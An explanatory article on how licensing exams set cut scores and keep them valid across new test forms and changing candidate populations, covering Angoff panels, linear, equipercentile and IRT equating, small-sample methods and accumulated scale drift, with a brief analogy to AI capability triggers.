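# Keeping Cut Scores Valid as Tests and Populations Change, from Professional Licensing to AI Capability Triggers

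## What a cut score is and what can change around it

A cut score is the point on a test's score scale at which a decision changes. Candidates at or above it pass, and those below it fail. Schools use cut scores to sort pupils into levels such as basic and proficient, universities use them in admissions, and professional bodies use them to decide who may work as a nurse, a lawyer or a court reporter.

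In the professions, the decision is whether to grant a license or a certificate. A license is legal permission to practice. O'Neill, Marks and Reynolds (2005), in *Re-Evaluating the NCLEX-RN Passing Standard*, describe licensing as a government's way of limiting a profession to people who have shown at least minimal competence. Certification usually attests to more than minimal competence. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) uses medicine as an example. A physician needs a license from the state medical board, and may then train further and take a specialty board's examinations to become certified. In teaching, however, certification is mandatory and so functions as a license.

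People set a cut score on one occasion, with particular questions and candidates in mind. The score then stays in use for years while the questions, the candidates and the profession change. Statistics alone cannot determine whether it is still appropriate, because it rests on a judgment.

### The standard in words and the score that represents it

A cut score is a point on a score scale that represents a performance standard, the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose. The measurement theorist Michael Kane made this distinction in 1994, and *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) uses his definition to teach the subject. Kane called the standard the "conceptual version" of the desired competence and the cut score its "operational version".

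The American examinations for osteopathic physicians show the difference between a performance standard and a cut score. According to *Standard Setting*, published by the National Board of Osteopathic Medical Examiners, passing Level 1 or Level 2 shows the minimal competence for safe and effective practice under supervision, and passing Level 3 shows it for unsupervised practice. These performance standards contain no number, and their wording would not change if the examination had twice as many questions.

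Testing organizations use the terms "cut score" and "performance standard" loosely. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which runs the NCLEX examinations for American nurses, calls its cut score, a number on a scale, the "passing standard." NCSBN's *Passing Standard* describes this number as reflecting the nursing ability that competent entry-level practice currently requires. That required ability is the performance standard. The Council of Europe separates performance standards from content standards, which list what a person should know and be able to do. In a licensing program, the test plan largely serves as the content standard by setting the topics and how many questions each one gets.

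A program that tests many thousands of people a year needs several test forms, each with its own questions built to the same plan. Even carefully written forms differ somewhat in difficulty. *Scaling* (Tong and Kolen, 2010) gives the example of two students who each answer 20 of 30 questions correctly, on forms from different years. Their raw scores, the number of right answers, are equal, but if the first year's form was easier, the second student has shown more ability. Programs therefore use equating, a statistical adjustment for differences in difficulty, to convert raw scores to a reported scale, on which a given number should represent the same ability whichever form a person took. The two 20s might become a 14 and a 15. The cut score can then stay fixed on the reported scale while the number of right answers needed to reach it varies from form to form.

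The test-taking population is everyone who sits the test in a given period, and its make-up affects the pass rate. O'Neill and colleagues used 2002 and 2003 scores on the NCLEX-RN, the examination for registered nurses, to project pass rates under the cut score then in force. They projected that 87.4% of first-time candidates educated in the United States would pass, compared with 72.6% of all candidates, including repeaters and people trained abroad.

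### How an Angoff panel produces a cut score

To turn the words into a number, a licensing body holds a standard-setting study, in which people who know the work judge how a barely qualified candidate would do on the test. The most common procedure is named after William Angoff, who described it in 1971. In the version in his main text, a judge marks each question 1 if a "minimally acceptable person" would answer it correctly and 0 if not, and the sum is the cut score. Practitioners mostly adopted a variation from his footnote, in which the judge states the probability that such a person would answer each question correctly.

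Some judges find it awkward to estimate probabilities. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* (2006), suggest that these judges imagine 100 borderline test takers and decide how many would get the question right. On a question with four options, the estimate should ordinarily be at least 0.25, since random guessing gives a 0.25 chance of a correct answer.

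Suppose three judges rate a test of five such questions.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Judge A expects a barely qualified candidate to earn 3.3 points, Judge B 2.9 and Judge C 3.4. The panel recommends the average, 3.2. Scores are whole numbers, so the average has to be rounded, and on a test this short the rounding matters a great deal. If the panel's estimates are right and the answers are independent, a barely qualified candidate has about a 39% chance of scoring 4 or more and about a 76% chance of scoring 3 or more. Cizek advises rounding up. Rounding matters less on longer tests, but any cut score will still fail some people who deserve to pass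 and pass some who don't.

If question 5 is replaced with an easier one that the judges rate at 0.90 on average, the sum rises from 3.2 to 3.7. The barely qualified candidate is as able as before, so the performance standard has not changed, but the score that represents it has. A California regulation, cited in the Court Reporters Board of California's *Criterion Referenced Passpoint Setting*, requires the board to use Angoff's method and lets passing scores "vary moderately with changes in test composition". The California Department of Consumer Affairs describes the aim as applying minimum standards to all candidates "regardless of the form of the examination administered".

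Real panels take longer. For the NCLEX-RN in 2003, nine registered nurses, one of them newly licensed, practiced on 30 questions and then rated 300 more in batches of 25. After each batch they discussed their differences and could revise their ratings. They could also compare their estimates with statistical predictions of how candidates near the existing cut score would do. Such discussion narrows disagreement but doesn't end it. In Cizek's worked example, with 13 judges and ten questions, the judges' individual averages ranged from 57% to 82% correct in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second, while the panel's average rose only from 72.6% to 73.8%. The panel then recommends a cut score to the body with legal authority over the license, which makes the decision.

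### Why there is no true cut score to find

Most specialists no longer treat a cut score such as 73.8% as an estimate of a true value that more judges would find more precisely, though by Cizek's account many early standard setters did. Zieky and Perie hold that even perfectly selected and trained judges, using a perfect method, would have no true cut score to discover. O'Neill and colleagues explain that even if researchers could link every test score to the probability that a nurse will make a clinical error, somebody would still have to decide how much error is acceptable, and people would differ.

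Gene Glass, an educational researcher, concluded in 1978 that attempts to set standards were arbitrary. Kane and Kane (2018), writing for bar examiners, accept that standards are judgments but argue that they need not be capricious. They compare a cut score to the income limit for food assistance. A household one dollar over the limit is no better fed than one a dollar under it, but the program needs a line, and people can argue sensibly about where to put it. On this view, a cut score is sound if it achieves its purpose without unacceptable drawbacks.

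Evidence can narrow the choice of cut score, and Kane and Kane use the dose-response curve from medicine to show how far. If a drug does nothing below a dose of 30 and works fully just above it, the data nearly determine the dose. If the response rises gradually across the whole range, a wide range of doses is reasonable, and doctors have to weigh benefit against side effects. High-stakes examinations usually resemble the second case. A cut score that is too low exposes the public to incompetent practitioners, while one that is too high keeps competent people out of a career and makes clients pay more or go without.

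A particular cut score therefore rests on an argument whose parts other people can check. They can ask whether the panel was qualified and followed a reasonable procedure, whether the judges agreed with one another, and whether the result fits other evidence. NBOME checks its Angoff results against the Hofstee method, in which panelists state the lowest and highest failure rates and passing percentages they would accept, instead of judging individual questions. Similar results from the two methods support each other.

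Some of these arguments are weak. O'Neill and colleagues could not release NCSBN's confidential panel results, so they published invented figures close to the real ones. In their example, the nine judges together recommend a cut score that would pass 67.0% of first-time candidates educated in the United States. Without the two strictest judges, the recommended score would pass 78.6%. A 1993 National Academy of Education report on the Angoff method in American school testing raised a more basic objection. It found evidence that judges could not form a stable picture of a borderline student and keep it in mind, and called the procedure "fundamentally flawed". Three years later, Cizek noted that researchers had hardly tested this criticism, and licensing bodies kept using the method.

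If the objection is even partly right, the cut score depends more on what judges know about actual candidates than the official account suggests. Zieky and Perie concede something close to this. They point out that nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes to count as proficient in physical education, because ideas about what people should be able to do depend on what people can do. They would rather give judges good data about real performance than leave each judge to guess.

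### What can change afterwards

A panel's argument for a cut score applies to the conditions under which the panel met. The questions, the test plan, the candidates or the work may later change, and these changes can affect the cut score and the performance standard differently.

New questions may change the number of right answers needed to reach the cut score, but they don't change the standard. In the example above, swapping one question raised the sum from 3.2 to 3.7. According to Castle Worldwide's *Performance standards and the standard setting process* (2021), an overview by a testing company, a new form does not necessarily need a new panel, because equating can adjust for the difference in difficulty.

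A new test plan is a more serious change because it puts the cut score in doubt. The judges estimated performance on questions drawn from the old plan. If the new plan gives more weight to topics in which beginners are weak, the old score may be harder to reach than the panel intended. The performance standard is in doubt only if the program rewrote the plan because the job had changed. If the program found a better way to sample the same work, the standard can stay as written. NCSBN reconsiders its cut score whenever the test plan changes, and its 2003 panel rated a form that followed the new plan.

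A change in the candidates should not change the standard or the cut score. The standard describes what the job requires, so a weaker cohort should fail more often. NCSBN's board looks at the college admission scores of school leavers interested in nursing, but O'Neill and colleagues report that it uses them only to explain unexpected pass rates, never to raise or lower the cut score. Castle Worldwide nonetheless recommends a yearly check for changes such as a surge in repeat candidates or a shift in candidates' schooling, because the statistics behind a reported scale assume similar candidates over time. O'Neill and colleagues describe a narrower assumption for the Rasch model, which underlies the NCLEX scale. The group can be stronger or weaker as long as the questions keep their order and spacing of difficulty. New schooling can upset that order if it makes some topics easier and others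 harder, which puts the cut score in doubt even though the job is the same.

The consequences that a board weighed when it set a cut score can also change with the candidates. Kane and Kane describe a cut score that falls near the middle of a lower-scoring group's scores and in the lower tail of a higher-scoring group's. Moving it slightly changes the first group's pass rate a lot and the second's very little. If the lower-scoring group grows, an unchanged cut score will fail more people than the board expected. A change in candidates casts doubt on the performance standard only indirectly, because a later panel of judges who have met different candidates may picture the borderline candidate differently. A licensing body has good reason to resist that shift, since patients need the same protection as before.

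When the work changes, the performance standard comes into doubt first, and then the cut score. NCSBN's board raised the NCLEX-RN cut score from -0.35 to -0.28 logits in April 2004 because newly licensed nurses were caring for sicker patients. A logit is the unit of the Rasch scale, which places people's ability and questions' difficulty on one line. A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and the chance falls as ability drops below difficulty. For a question of difficulty zero, the change raised the expected success rate at the cut score from 41% to 43%. NCSBN (2013) announced a further rise, from -0.16 to 0.00, for the same reason, which raised that rate from 46% to 50%. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that a narrower legal scope of practice, or automation of complex procedures, might warrant a lower standard. Several changes can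 also happen at once, as in 2013, when the new cut score took effect together with a new test plan.

AI developers also pair a description with a number. A capability threshold, the counterpart of a performance standard, describes what an AI model could do that would call for stronger safeguards, such as giving a person without scientific training serious help toward a biological weapon. A capability trigger, the counterpart of a cut score, is the evaluation result at which the developer acts as if the model may have reached the threshold, such as a certain share of correct answers on a set of laboratory problems. Here a high score leads to restrictions, whereas on a nursing exam it leads to a license. The evaluation's questions, the skills it covers, the models that take it and the danger the safeguards should prevent can all change, as their counterparts in nursing do. Those changes build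 up over years in nursing, but AI developers replace both models and evaluations within months.

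## Carrying a cut score to a new test form by equating

When a program introduces a new form, it has to find the score on that form that requires the same ability as the old cut score. Equating needs data that separate the difficulty of the forms from the ability of the groups taking them, because average scores reflect both. *Linking and Equating I CTT Methods* (Kolen, 2025) describes a 40-question test whose average rises from 27 one year to 30 in another year, on a different form. The new form may be easier, the new group may know more, or both, but only a difference in difficulty calls for a new cut score.

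### Random groups and anchor items

One solution is the random-groups design, in which administrators hand out the old and new forms alternately, so that neighboring candidates get different ones. Both groups then come from the same population, and any difference in their scores beyond chance comes from the forms. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) reports that two American college admission tests use this design, the ACT and, since its 2016 redesign, the SAT. The design rests on few assumptions, but it needs large samples and exposes the old questions to more candidates, who may pass them on.

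A program that gives one form in spring and another in autumn cannot assign candidates to forms at random, but it can use the anchor-item design, in which the two forms share some questions. The analyst uses scores on these anchor items to measure how far the two groups differ in ability, and attributes the rest of the difference in total scores to the forms. The SAT first used anchors for equating in 1941.

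Anchor items can count toward the score or sit in a separate, unscored section. Candidates must not be able to recognize an unscored section, because they may put less effort into it and make their group look weaker than it is. Moses repeats a long-standing rule that an anchor should have at least 20 questions or 20% of the test. The anchor should also match the whole test in content and average difficulty. Anchor items that count toward the score should appear in similar positions on both forms.

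### Linear equating, with a worked example

Linear equating matches scores that lie equally far from their averages, measured in standard deviations. If y is a score on the old form, the matching score x on the new form is

x = (new mean) + (new SD ÷ old SD) × (y − old mean).

The standard deviations matter because one form can be easier for weak candidates and harder for strong ones. *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* (Bramley, 2020) used data in which 15 points out of 60 on one form matched 17.2 on another, while 45 matched 44.2.

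In an invented example, a 100-question test has a cut score of 70. The old and new forms share 20 anchor items, and a different group took each form.

| Group | Test mean | Test SD | Anchor mean | Anchor SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the old form | 74 | 10 | 15.0 | 3 |
| Took the new form | 72 | 10 | 15.6 | 3 |

If the program assumes the groups are equally able, it can apply the formula directly. The cut of 70 is 0.4 standard deviations below the old mean, and the score in the same position on the new form is 68.

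The anchor scores contradict that assumption, since the new group did better on the shared questions. Chained linear equating uses this information by converting the cut twice, once within each group:

1. In the old group, 70 lies 0.4 standard deviations below the test mean. The anchor score in the same position is 15 − 0.4 × 3 = 13.8.
2. In the new group, an anchor score of 13.8 lies 0.6 standard deviations below the anchor mean, since (13.8 − 15.6) ÷ 3 = −0.6. The score in the same position on the new form is 72 − 0.6 × 10 = 66.

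The program should therefore move the cut from 70 to 66. The new form is about four points harder, but the average dropped only two points because a stronger group took it. Running the chain backward shows how high a standard the other cuts would set. The pass rates below assume normally distributed scores.

| Cut on the new form | Basis | Equivalent score on the old form | New candidates who pass |
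|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | Chained linear equating | 70 | 73% |
| 68 | Groups assumed equal | 72 | 66% |
| 70 | Cut left alone | 74 | 58% |

Leaving the cut at 70 would fail about one in five of the new candidates who had shown the required ability. A cut of 68 would keep the pass rate at the old group's 66%, but it would hold the new, stronger group to a higher standard.

Poststratification methods instead use the same anchor to predict how each group would have done on the form it did not take. In the linear version that testing specialists attribute to Ledyard Tucker, the cut depends on the correlation between anchor and test. In this example it is 68 minus twice that correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 gives 66.4 and a perfect correlation gives 66. The weaker the correlation, the closer the cut is to the equal-groups answer. Moses concludes from several comparisons that poststratification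 has less error when the groups are similar and that chaining has less when they are not.

### Equipercentile equating

Linear equating shifts the scale and stretches it evenly, so it can't fit a new form that is harder only in the middle of the range. Equipercentile equating instead matches scores with the same percentile rank. The analyst finds the percentage of candidates who score below the old cut, then finds the score on the new form with the same percentage below it. With anchor items, the analyst can do this twice, first from the old form to the anchor within the group that took the old form, then from the anchor to the new form within the group that took the new form.

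Test scores are whole numbers, so a score on one form seldom has an exact match on the other. The analyst therefore treats scores as continuous, and a 28 on one form might become a 27.6 on the other. The raw percentages are also irregular, especially where few people score, so analysts usually smooth them first. Smoothing reduces random error but adds a little bias. When the two score distributions have the same shape, equipercentile and linear equating give nearly the same answer, and the linear method needs fewer candidates.

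### Equating by item response theory

Item response theory models the chance that a person answers a particular question correctly. *Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025) divides equating by this theory into three steps: choosing a design, putting the estimates for both forms on one scale, and converting the scores. In the Rasch model, the simplest version, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

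P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ)).

Both quantities are in logits. The model determines only the differences between abilities and difficulties, so the zero point is arbitrary, and separate analyses of two groups will put it in different places. Anchor items, the questions both groups answer, align the two scales. Suppose these questions average 0 logits in the old group's analysis and −0.2 in the new group's, where they look easier because the group is stronger. Adding 0.2 to every difficulty and ability in the new analysis puts them on the old scale.

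The cut score is then a fixed ability on that scale. To find the matching score on a form, the analyst adds up the probabilities that a person of that ability answers each question correctly. An Angoff panel does the same sum, but its probabilities come from judges instead of candidates' answers. If the cut is at 0.4 logits, the matching score is about 60 on a form of 100 questions that all have difficulty 0, and about 55 if every question is 0.2 logits harder.

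The membership examination of the Royal Colleges of Physicians of the United Kingdom, MRCP(UK), used to convene a panel for every sitting to set the pass mark, and then switched to equating. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* (McManus, Chis and colleagues, 2014) describes the steps for Part 1, a multiple-choice paper. The colleges analyzed all sittings from 2004 to mid-2008 together, using only UK graduates, and set the scale so that these candidates averaged 500 with a standard deviation of 100. On that scale, the pass mark from the last sitting judged by a panel was 521, and the colleges kept it for later sittings. About a third of the questions at each later sitting were anchor items with known difficulties. Analysts used them to place the new questions on the scale and then converted 521 into a percentage of correct answers for that paper.

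A testing program that has already estimated the difficulty of every question can work out the cut score before anyone takes the form. This is called pre-equating. The estimates can be wrong if a question becomes harder or easier when it appears in a new position or alongside different questions. Most of these methods also require a test that measures roughly a single ability. That requirement may be less strict in practice. *The biggest equating study in the world… ever* (Benton and Carroll, 2025) found that the methods held up on real examinations even where the models fitted less well than guidelines recommend.

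### What has to be true of the two forms

An analyst can compute a conversion between any two sets of scores, even unrelated ones. A conversion between two columns of random numbers would contain no information about anyone's ability. Moses sets out the conditions under which equated scores are interchangeable. Real programs meet these conditions only approximately.

The forms must measure the same knowledge or skill. Suppose a new nursing form replaces half of its drug calculations with questions about talking to patients. Equating can still make the pass rates agree, but different people will pass, and the rates will agree only for groups with the same mix of strengths as the group used for equating. Neil Dorans, a specialist in linking test scores, has argued that scores from different tests should be aligned only if they correlate at 0.866 or more, the level at which knowing one score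 halves the uncertainty in predicting the other. Redesigned tests often fail this condition. Time limits, permitted aids and other testing conditions also have to match.

The forms must be equally reliable, and their reliability should be high. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Suppose a program shortens its test and the typical error in a candidate's score doubles from 3 points to 6. A candidate whose long-run average is 4 points below the cut passes the longer test about 9% of the time and the shorter one about 25% of the time. A candidate whose average is 4 points above the cut passes the longer test about 91% of the time and the shorter one about 75% of the time. A conversion table can't correct this, because the extra errors differ from person to person.

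That example also violates equity, the condition that a candidate of any ability should have no reason to prefer one form over the other. Strict equity requires people of each ability to have the same distribution of scores on both forms, and forms that meet this requirement would hardly need equating. A weaker version, first-order equity, requires only that each candidate have the same expected score on both.

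Symmetry means that converting a score to the other form and back returns the original score. Regression, the usual way to predict one quantity from another, does not have this property, because its predictions shrink toward the average. If two equally difficult forms each have a mean of 74 and a standard deviation of 10, and they correlate at 0.8, regression converts a cut of 70 on one form to 70.8 on the other, and converts 70.8 back to 71.4. A program that carried its cut score forward this way would raise it with every new form, even though the forms stayed equally hard.

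Population invariance means that the conversion should come out the same whichever group supplies the data. The usual index of departure from invariance is the root mean square of the groups' differences from the combined result, divided by the standard deviation of scores. If two equally large groups put the new cut at 65 and 67, and the combined data put it at 66, each group differs from the combined result by one point. With a standard deviation of 10, the index is 0.1. Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan, who wrote a standard textbook on equating, caution that such an index can hide the gap between the groups themselves, which is two points here.

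McManus and colleagues tested 5,329 MRCP(UK) Part 1 questions to see whether UK and non-UK graduates with the same overall performance did equally well on them. They did not on 52% of the questions, and about as many of these favored UK graduates as favored the others. Anchor items were relatively easier for UK graduates, while the other questions were relatively easier for graduates from elsewhere. The colleges estimated the score conversion from UK graduates alone and applied it to everyone. If they had used the other candidates instead, the pass mark might have been somewhat different.

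### Programs with few candidates

Equating is less precise with fewer candidates, and specialist certifications may test only a few dozen people a year. The standard error of equating measures how much the converted score would vary if other samples of candidates had taken the forms. In the worked example, if scores are normal and the anchor correlates with the test at 0.8, the standard error of the new cut is about 10 ÷ √N points, where N is the number of candidates who take each form. That is 2 points with 25 candidates, 1 point with 100 and half a point with 400. Differences of at least half a point are commonly treated as important, because smaller ones often disappear when scores are rounded. Equating error also builds up over many forms, since each new link adds more.

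Leaving scores unadjusted adds no sampling error, but it leaves an error equal to the actual difference in difficulty at the cut. In the worked example that difference is 4 points, so equating does better even with 25 candidates on each form. If the forms differed by only 1 point, equating would do better only with more than about 100 candidates. A program seldom knows the true difference, and has to rely on how carefully it built the forms and on any earlier trials of the questions. In the First World War, for example, the US Army assigned the questions of its Army Alpha intelligence test to forms at random, checked the forms' difficulty, and treated unadjusted scores on the forms it kept as interchangeable.

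Several compromises use less information than full linear equating:

- Mean equating adjusts only for the difference in averages and ignores the standard deviations, which small samples estimate badly.
- Nominal weights mean equating also fixes in advance how much a point on the anchor is worth. In the worked example, the test is five times as long as the anchor, so the new group's lead of 0.6 counts for 3 points instead of 2 and the cut becomes 65.
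- The synthetic method averages the equated score with the unadjusted one. With equal weights, the cut in the example is 68.
- Circle-arc equating, which Livingston and Kim (2008), in *Small-Sample Equating by the Circle-Arc Method*, proposed, fixes the two ends of the conversion in advance, estimates one middle point from the data and draws an arc through all three.

The synthetic method, which averages the equated score with the unadjusted score, helps only if the forms are similar. Kim, von Davier and Haberman tested it on forms that differed markedly in difficulty, according to an abstract in *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), a bibliography from the National Council on Measurement in Education. Leaving scores unadjusted caused substantial bias, and the synthetic method's success depended on how similar the forms were.

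Benton and Carroll ran a much larger comparison, using 1,000 real examinations with at least 5,000 candidates each. They split each examination into two overlapping forms and used all the candidates' results to estimate the true conversion between them. They then drew samples of 50 to 2,000 candidates per form and tried 69 methods, varying the length of the anchor and the gap in ability between the groups. The table gives the average error of the best method when a quarter of each form was shared, as a percentage of the maximum mark.

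| Candidates per form | Groups equal | Groups about 0.4 SD apart | Groups about 0.8 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

These figures are slightly better than a program can expect in practice, because it cannot know beforehand which method will do best. When the groups were very different, the error was still 1.4% with 2,000 candidates per form. More candidates reduce sampling error, but the shared questions, only about five on a typical form, remain an imperfect measure of how two groups differ. For samples of 50 or 100, the best methods were mostly Rasch equating and a new relative of circle-arc equating that Benton and Carroll call odds-transform equating.

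Thirty-eight of the other methods beat leaving scores unadjusted in all 60 combinations of conditions. However, the researchers had split the questions at random, and some pairs of forms differed by eight or nine marks on average. They accept that unadjusted scores might do better where a program has outside reasons to expect forms of similar difficulty. A program that builds its forms from tested questions has such reasons, and with 30 candidates it may reasonably choose a compromise method or leave the cut score unchanged.

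Small programs also cannot easily check their own results. *Equating in small-scale language testing programs* compared seven methods at a university's English program, where 173 people had taken one form and 88 the other. Circle-arc equating had the least random error, but the study could not reliably measure bias because the program had no trustworthy conversion to compare with. Samuel Livingston, who co-invented the circle-arc method, sees a greater problem in samples that may not represent any population. *Effectiveness of Equating at the Passing Score for Exams* (Wolkowitz and Wright, 2019) found that bias at the passing score fell as samples grew, and it advises programs to document how much equating error they will accept and why.

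### Having a panel judge every form instead

A licensing body can avoid equating by holding a new standard-setting study for each form. Bramley lists reasons for doing so: the rules may require experts to take part in setting every cut score, samples may be too small for reliable statistics, security may rule out reusing questions, or the body may need a cut score before any candidate has sat the test. However, differences between panels, or between one panel's judgments on different days, then become differences in the standard.

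In a Korean study, *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams* (Yim and Shin, 2020), 16 nursing professors rated two mock versions of the national nursing examination. Their cut scores were 74.4 and 76.8. The second version may have been easier, or the professors may have expected more of candidates when they rated it, and the cut scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Two studies measured the errors directly and agree only in part. In *Maintaining Equivalent Cut Scores for Small Sample Test Forms*, Dwyer (2016) used a certification test that 4,397 people had taken and 13 panelists had rated. He split it into two forms with matching content and some shared questions, then repeatedly drew small samples of candidates and small panels. Equating with 10 to 100 candidates consistently gave cut scores with less bias and less random error than panels of 8 to 20 judges. He also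 used the shared questions to correct for one panel being stricter than another, but the results did not show whether this was better than setting the cut score afresh.

Bramley's simulation was more favorable to the judges. He built two 60-point forms from the answers of 15,731 candidates. His simulated judges' difficulty estimates correlated with the true difficulties at either 0.6, which is typical of published Angoff studies, or 0.9, which is optimistic. For comparison, he applied chained linear equating to 90 candidates per form, drawn either at random or from three schools in each group. He repeated each procedure 1,000 times at a low cut score of 15 and a high one of 45. In the table, typical error is the root mean square error, which combines bias and random error.

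| Method | Typical error, low cut | Typical error, high cut | Within 1 point, low cut | Within 1 point, high cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, correlation 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 49% | 52% |
| Judges, correlation 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 77% | 81% |
| Equating, 90 from three schools | 2.5 | 2.2 | 53% | 52% |
| Equating, 90 at random | 1.8 | 1.5 | 61% | 69% |

Typical judges were about as accurate as equating on a clustered sample and less accurate than equating on a random one. Only exceptionally good judges beat both. The simulation probably favors the judges, because it gave them the right average and spread of difficulty and scrambled only the order. Real judges tend to rate easy questions as too hard and hard ones as too easy, and a whole panel can be strict or lenient. In Dwyer's data, the correlations were only 0.39 to 0.49. Bramley also notes that he used a single dataset and forms built to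 be similar.

MRCP(UK)'s experience also supports equating, though less clearly. Under the old system, the colleges fixed in advance the range of pass rates they would accept, 30% to 40% for Part 1 and about 58% to 70% for Part 2, and combined it with Angoff judgments using a version of the Hofstee method. For Part 2, the recommended mark fell outside the agreed limits at 9 of 24 sittings, and the colleges used the nearest permitted pass rate instead. At those sittings, the limits decided who passed without taking account of the candidates' ability. After the change to equating, pass rates could differ more between sittings. The Part 1 pass rate for UK first-time candidates was 11.7 percentage points higher at the third sitting of the year than at the second, compared with 5.1 points before. McManus and colleagues think that stronger graduates probably take the examination at the first opportunity,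 which is the third sitting.

They also compared how well Part 1 results predicted Part 2 results. The correlation was 0.605 under the panels and 0.623 under equating, a small but statistically significant improvement. The two correlations come from different candidates in different years, so other changes could have contributed to the improvement.

Where a program can reuse some questions and has even a few dozen reasonably representative candidates, the evidence favors equating over convening a new panel for each form. Panel judgment remains the fallback when there are no shared questions or no candidate data. It is also useful as an occasional check on equating, because people who know the work never review a cut score carried forward by statistics alone. Every couple of years the colleges hold an Angoff exercise on a current paper and compare its result with the equated pass mark. As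 of 2014, they had not chosen to change the standard.

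## Telling a drifting scale from a changing population

Once a program carries its cut score forward by equating, years can pass before anyone judges the standard directly again. In that time, the ability that the cut represents may change without anyone noticing. The first visible sign is often a change in the pass rate, which can have several sources:

- Item drift is a change in the difficulty of one question relative to the others.
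- Scale drift is a gradual change in the ability that a given reported score represents.
- Population change is a real change in the ability of the people who take the test.

The pass rate should change only when the population does. Haertel (2004) explains in *The Behavior of Linking Items in Test Equating* that fairness requires certification agencies to hold their passing standards constant over time. If the scale drifts, two equally able candidates can get different results because they applied in different years.

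Item drift often begins when candidates share questions. According to *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination*, candidates in Korea pass so many questions to their peers that the original test can almost be reconstructed. Questions can also change in difficulty because of events outside the test. O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues (2013), in *How much item drift is too much?*, imagine a question about HIV that appears on a medical examination in 1986 and again in 1992. In 1986 it tests an obscure point of immunology, but by 1992 the topic is in the news, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence that the candidate knows immunology.

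### Why a pass rate cannot separate them

Suppose abilities, expressed as scores on the original form, are normally distributed with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 10. The cut is 65, so 84% of candidates pass.

| What happens | Mean ability | Ability needed to pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 | 65 | 84% |
| Candidates become weaker | 72.5 | 65 | 77% |
| The cut drifts up | 75 | 67.5 | 77% |
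| Candidates become weaker and the cut drifts down | 72.5 | 62.5 | 84% |

A pass rate can fall from 84% to 77% because the candidates are weaker or because the cut has drifted upward. If the candidates are weaker, the extra failures are correct. If the cut has drifted, about 7 in every 100 candidates fail although they have the required ability. A steady pass rate can also mislead, because a falling standard can hide a decline in the candidates' ability. In a small program, a fall to 77% may be due to chance, since with 100 candidates the standard error of an 84% pass rate is about 3.7 percentage points.

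In *Test Equating of the Medical Licensing Examination in 2003 and 2004*, Yim and Huh (2006) tried to explain why the pass rate in an unnamed OECD country rose from 86.6% in 2003 to 96.9% in 2004. The pass mark was 60% of the available points in both years, which was 294 points in 2003 and about 323 in 2004. Equating suggested that the 2004 examination was easier and that its candidates were more able. A score of 294 in 2003 was equivalent to about 343 in 2004, so candidates who scored between 323 and 343 in 2004 passed only because they took the easier examination.

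However, it is uncertain how much of the increase came from the test and how much from the candidates, because the two examinations had no questions in common. Experts instead paired 30 questions that covered the same content and required the same kind of thinking. If the 2004 question in a pair was easier, the analysis overestimated the 2004 candidates' ability.

Raw scores can move in the opposite direction to ability. In *Equating Test Scores with Different Linkage Plans Using IRT Observed-Score Equating*, Wiberg reports that the average score on the quantitative section of Sweden's college admissions test rose from 37.9 to 42.5 out of 80 between two autumn administrations. Over the same period, the average on a separate 40-question anchor test fell from 18.4 to 16.6, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The second group was apparently weaker and had an easier form. It was also larger,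 with 58,840 people compared with 40,431. Wiberg notes that larger groups typically have lower average scores, and links such growth to unemployment, which leads more people to apply to higher education.

### How small equating errors add up

A program that equates each new form to the previous one accumulates error with every link. Suppose each link has an independent random error of 0.5 points, as in the earlier worked example with 400 candidates per form. Independent errors partly cancel, so their variances add. After 16 links the variance is 16 × 0.25 = 4, and the typical error is √4 = 2 points. If the method also has a bias of 0.1 points, always in the same direction, the bias adds directly and reaches 1.6 points after 16 links.

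| Links in the chain | Typical random error | Accumulated bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

After 25 links, the bias and the random error each reach 2.5 points, as large as the drift that changed the pass rate from 84% to 77%. A program that introduces four forms a year reaches 25 links in about six years. The bias eventually exceeds the random error, but no one can detect it from a single equating, because the random error in one link is five times as large. With only 100 candidates per form, the random error is 1 point per link and reaches 2.5 points after about six links.

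Good practice slows this process but does not stop it. Dorans and Haberman (2011), in *Sources of Score Scale Inconsistency*, conclude that even when a program equates under desirable conditions, random variation can add up to substantial shifts over time. Moses notes that continuous testing makes the problem worse because it requires more links, with fewer candidates in each. Guo (2010), in *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings*, gives a formula for estimating a program's accumulated random error from summary statistics of past administrations. The formula covers only sampling error, so a program with a low estimate can still have a large bias.

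Linking each new form to several old ones reduces error and makes a bad link easier to spot. If four links have independent errors of 0.5 points, their average has an error of 0.25, and a bad link stands out because it disagrees with the other three. The SAT linked each new form to four old forms from 1994 to 2016. *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2011) used data from 44 SAT administrations to examine what would have happened with single links. The single-link conversions moved further from the official ones as the number of equatings grew. The paper modeled this as a random walk, in which each step starts where the last one ended and nothing pulls the scale back. The official conversions also contained some error, so the comparison shows only how far the two procedures diverged.

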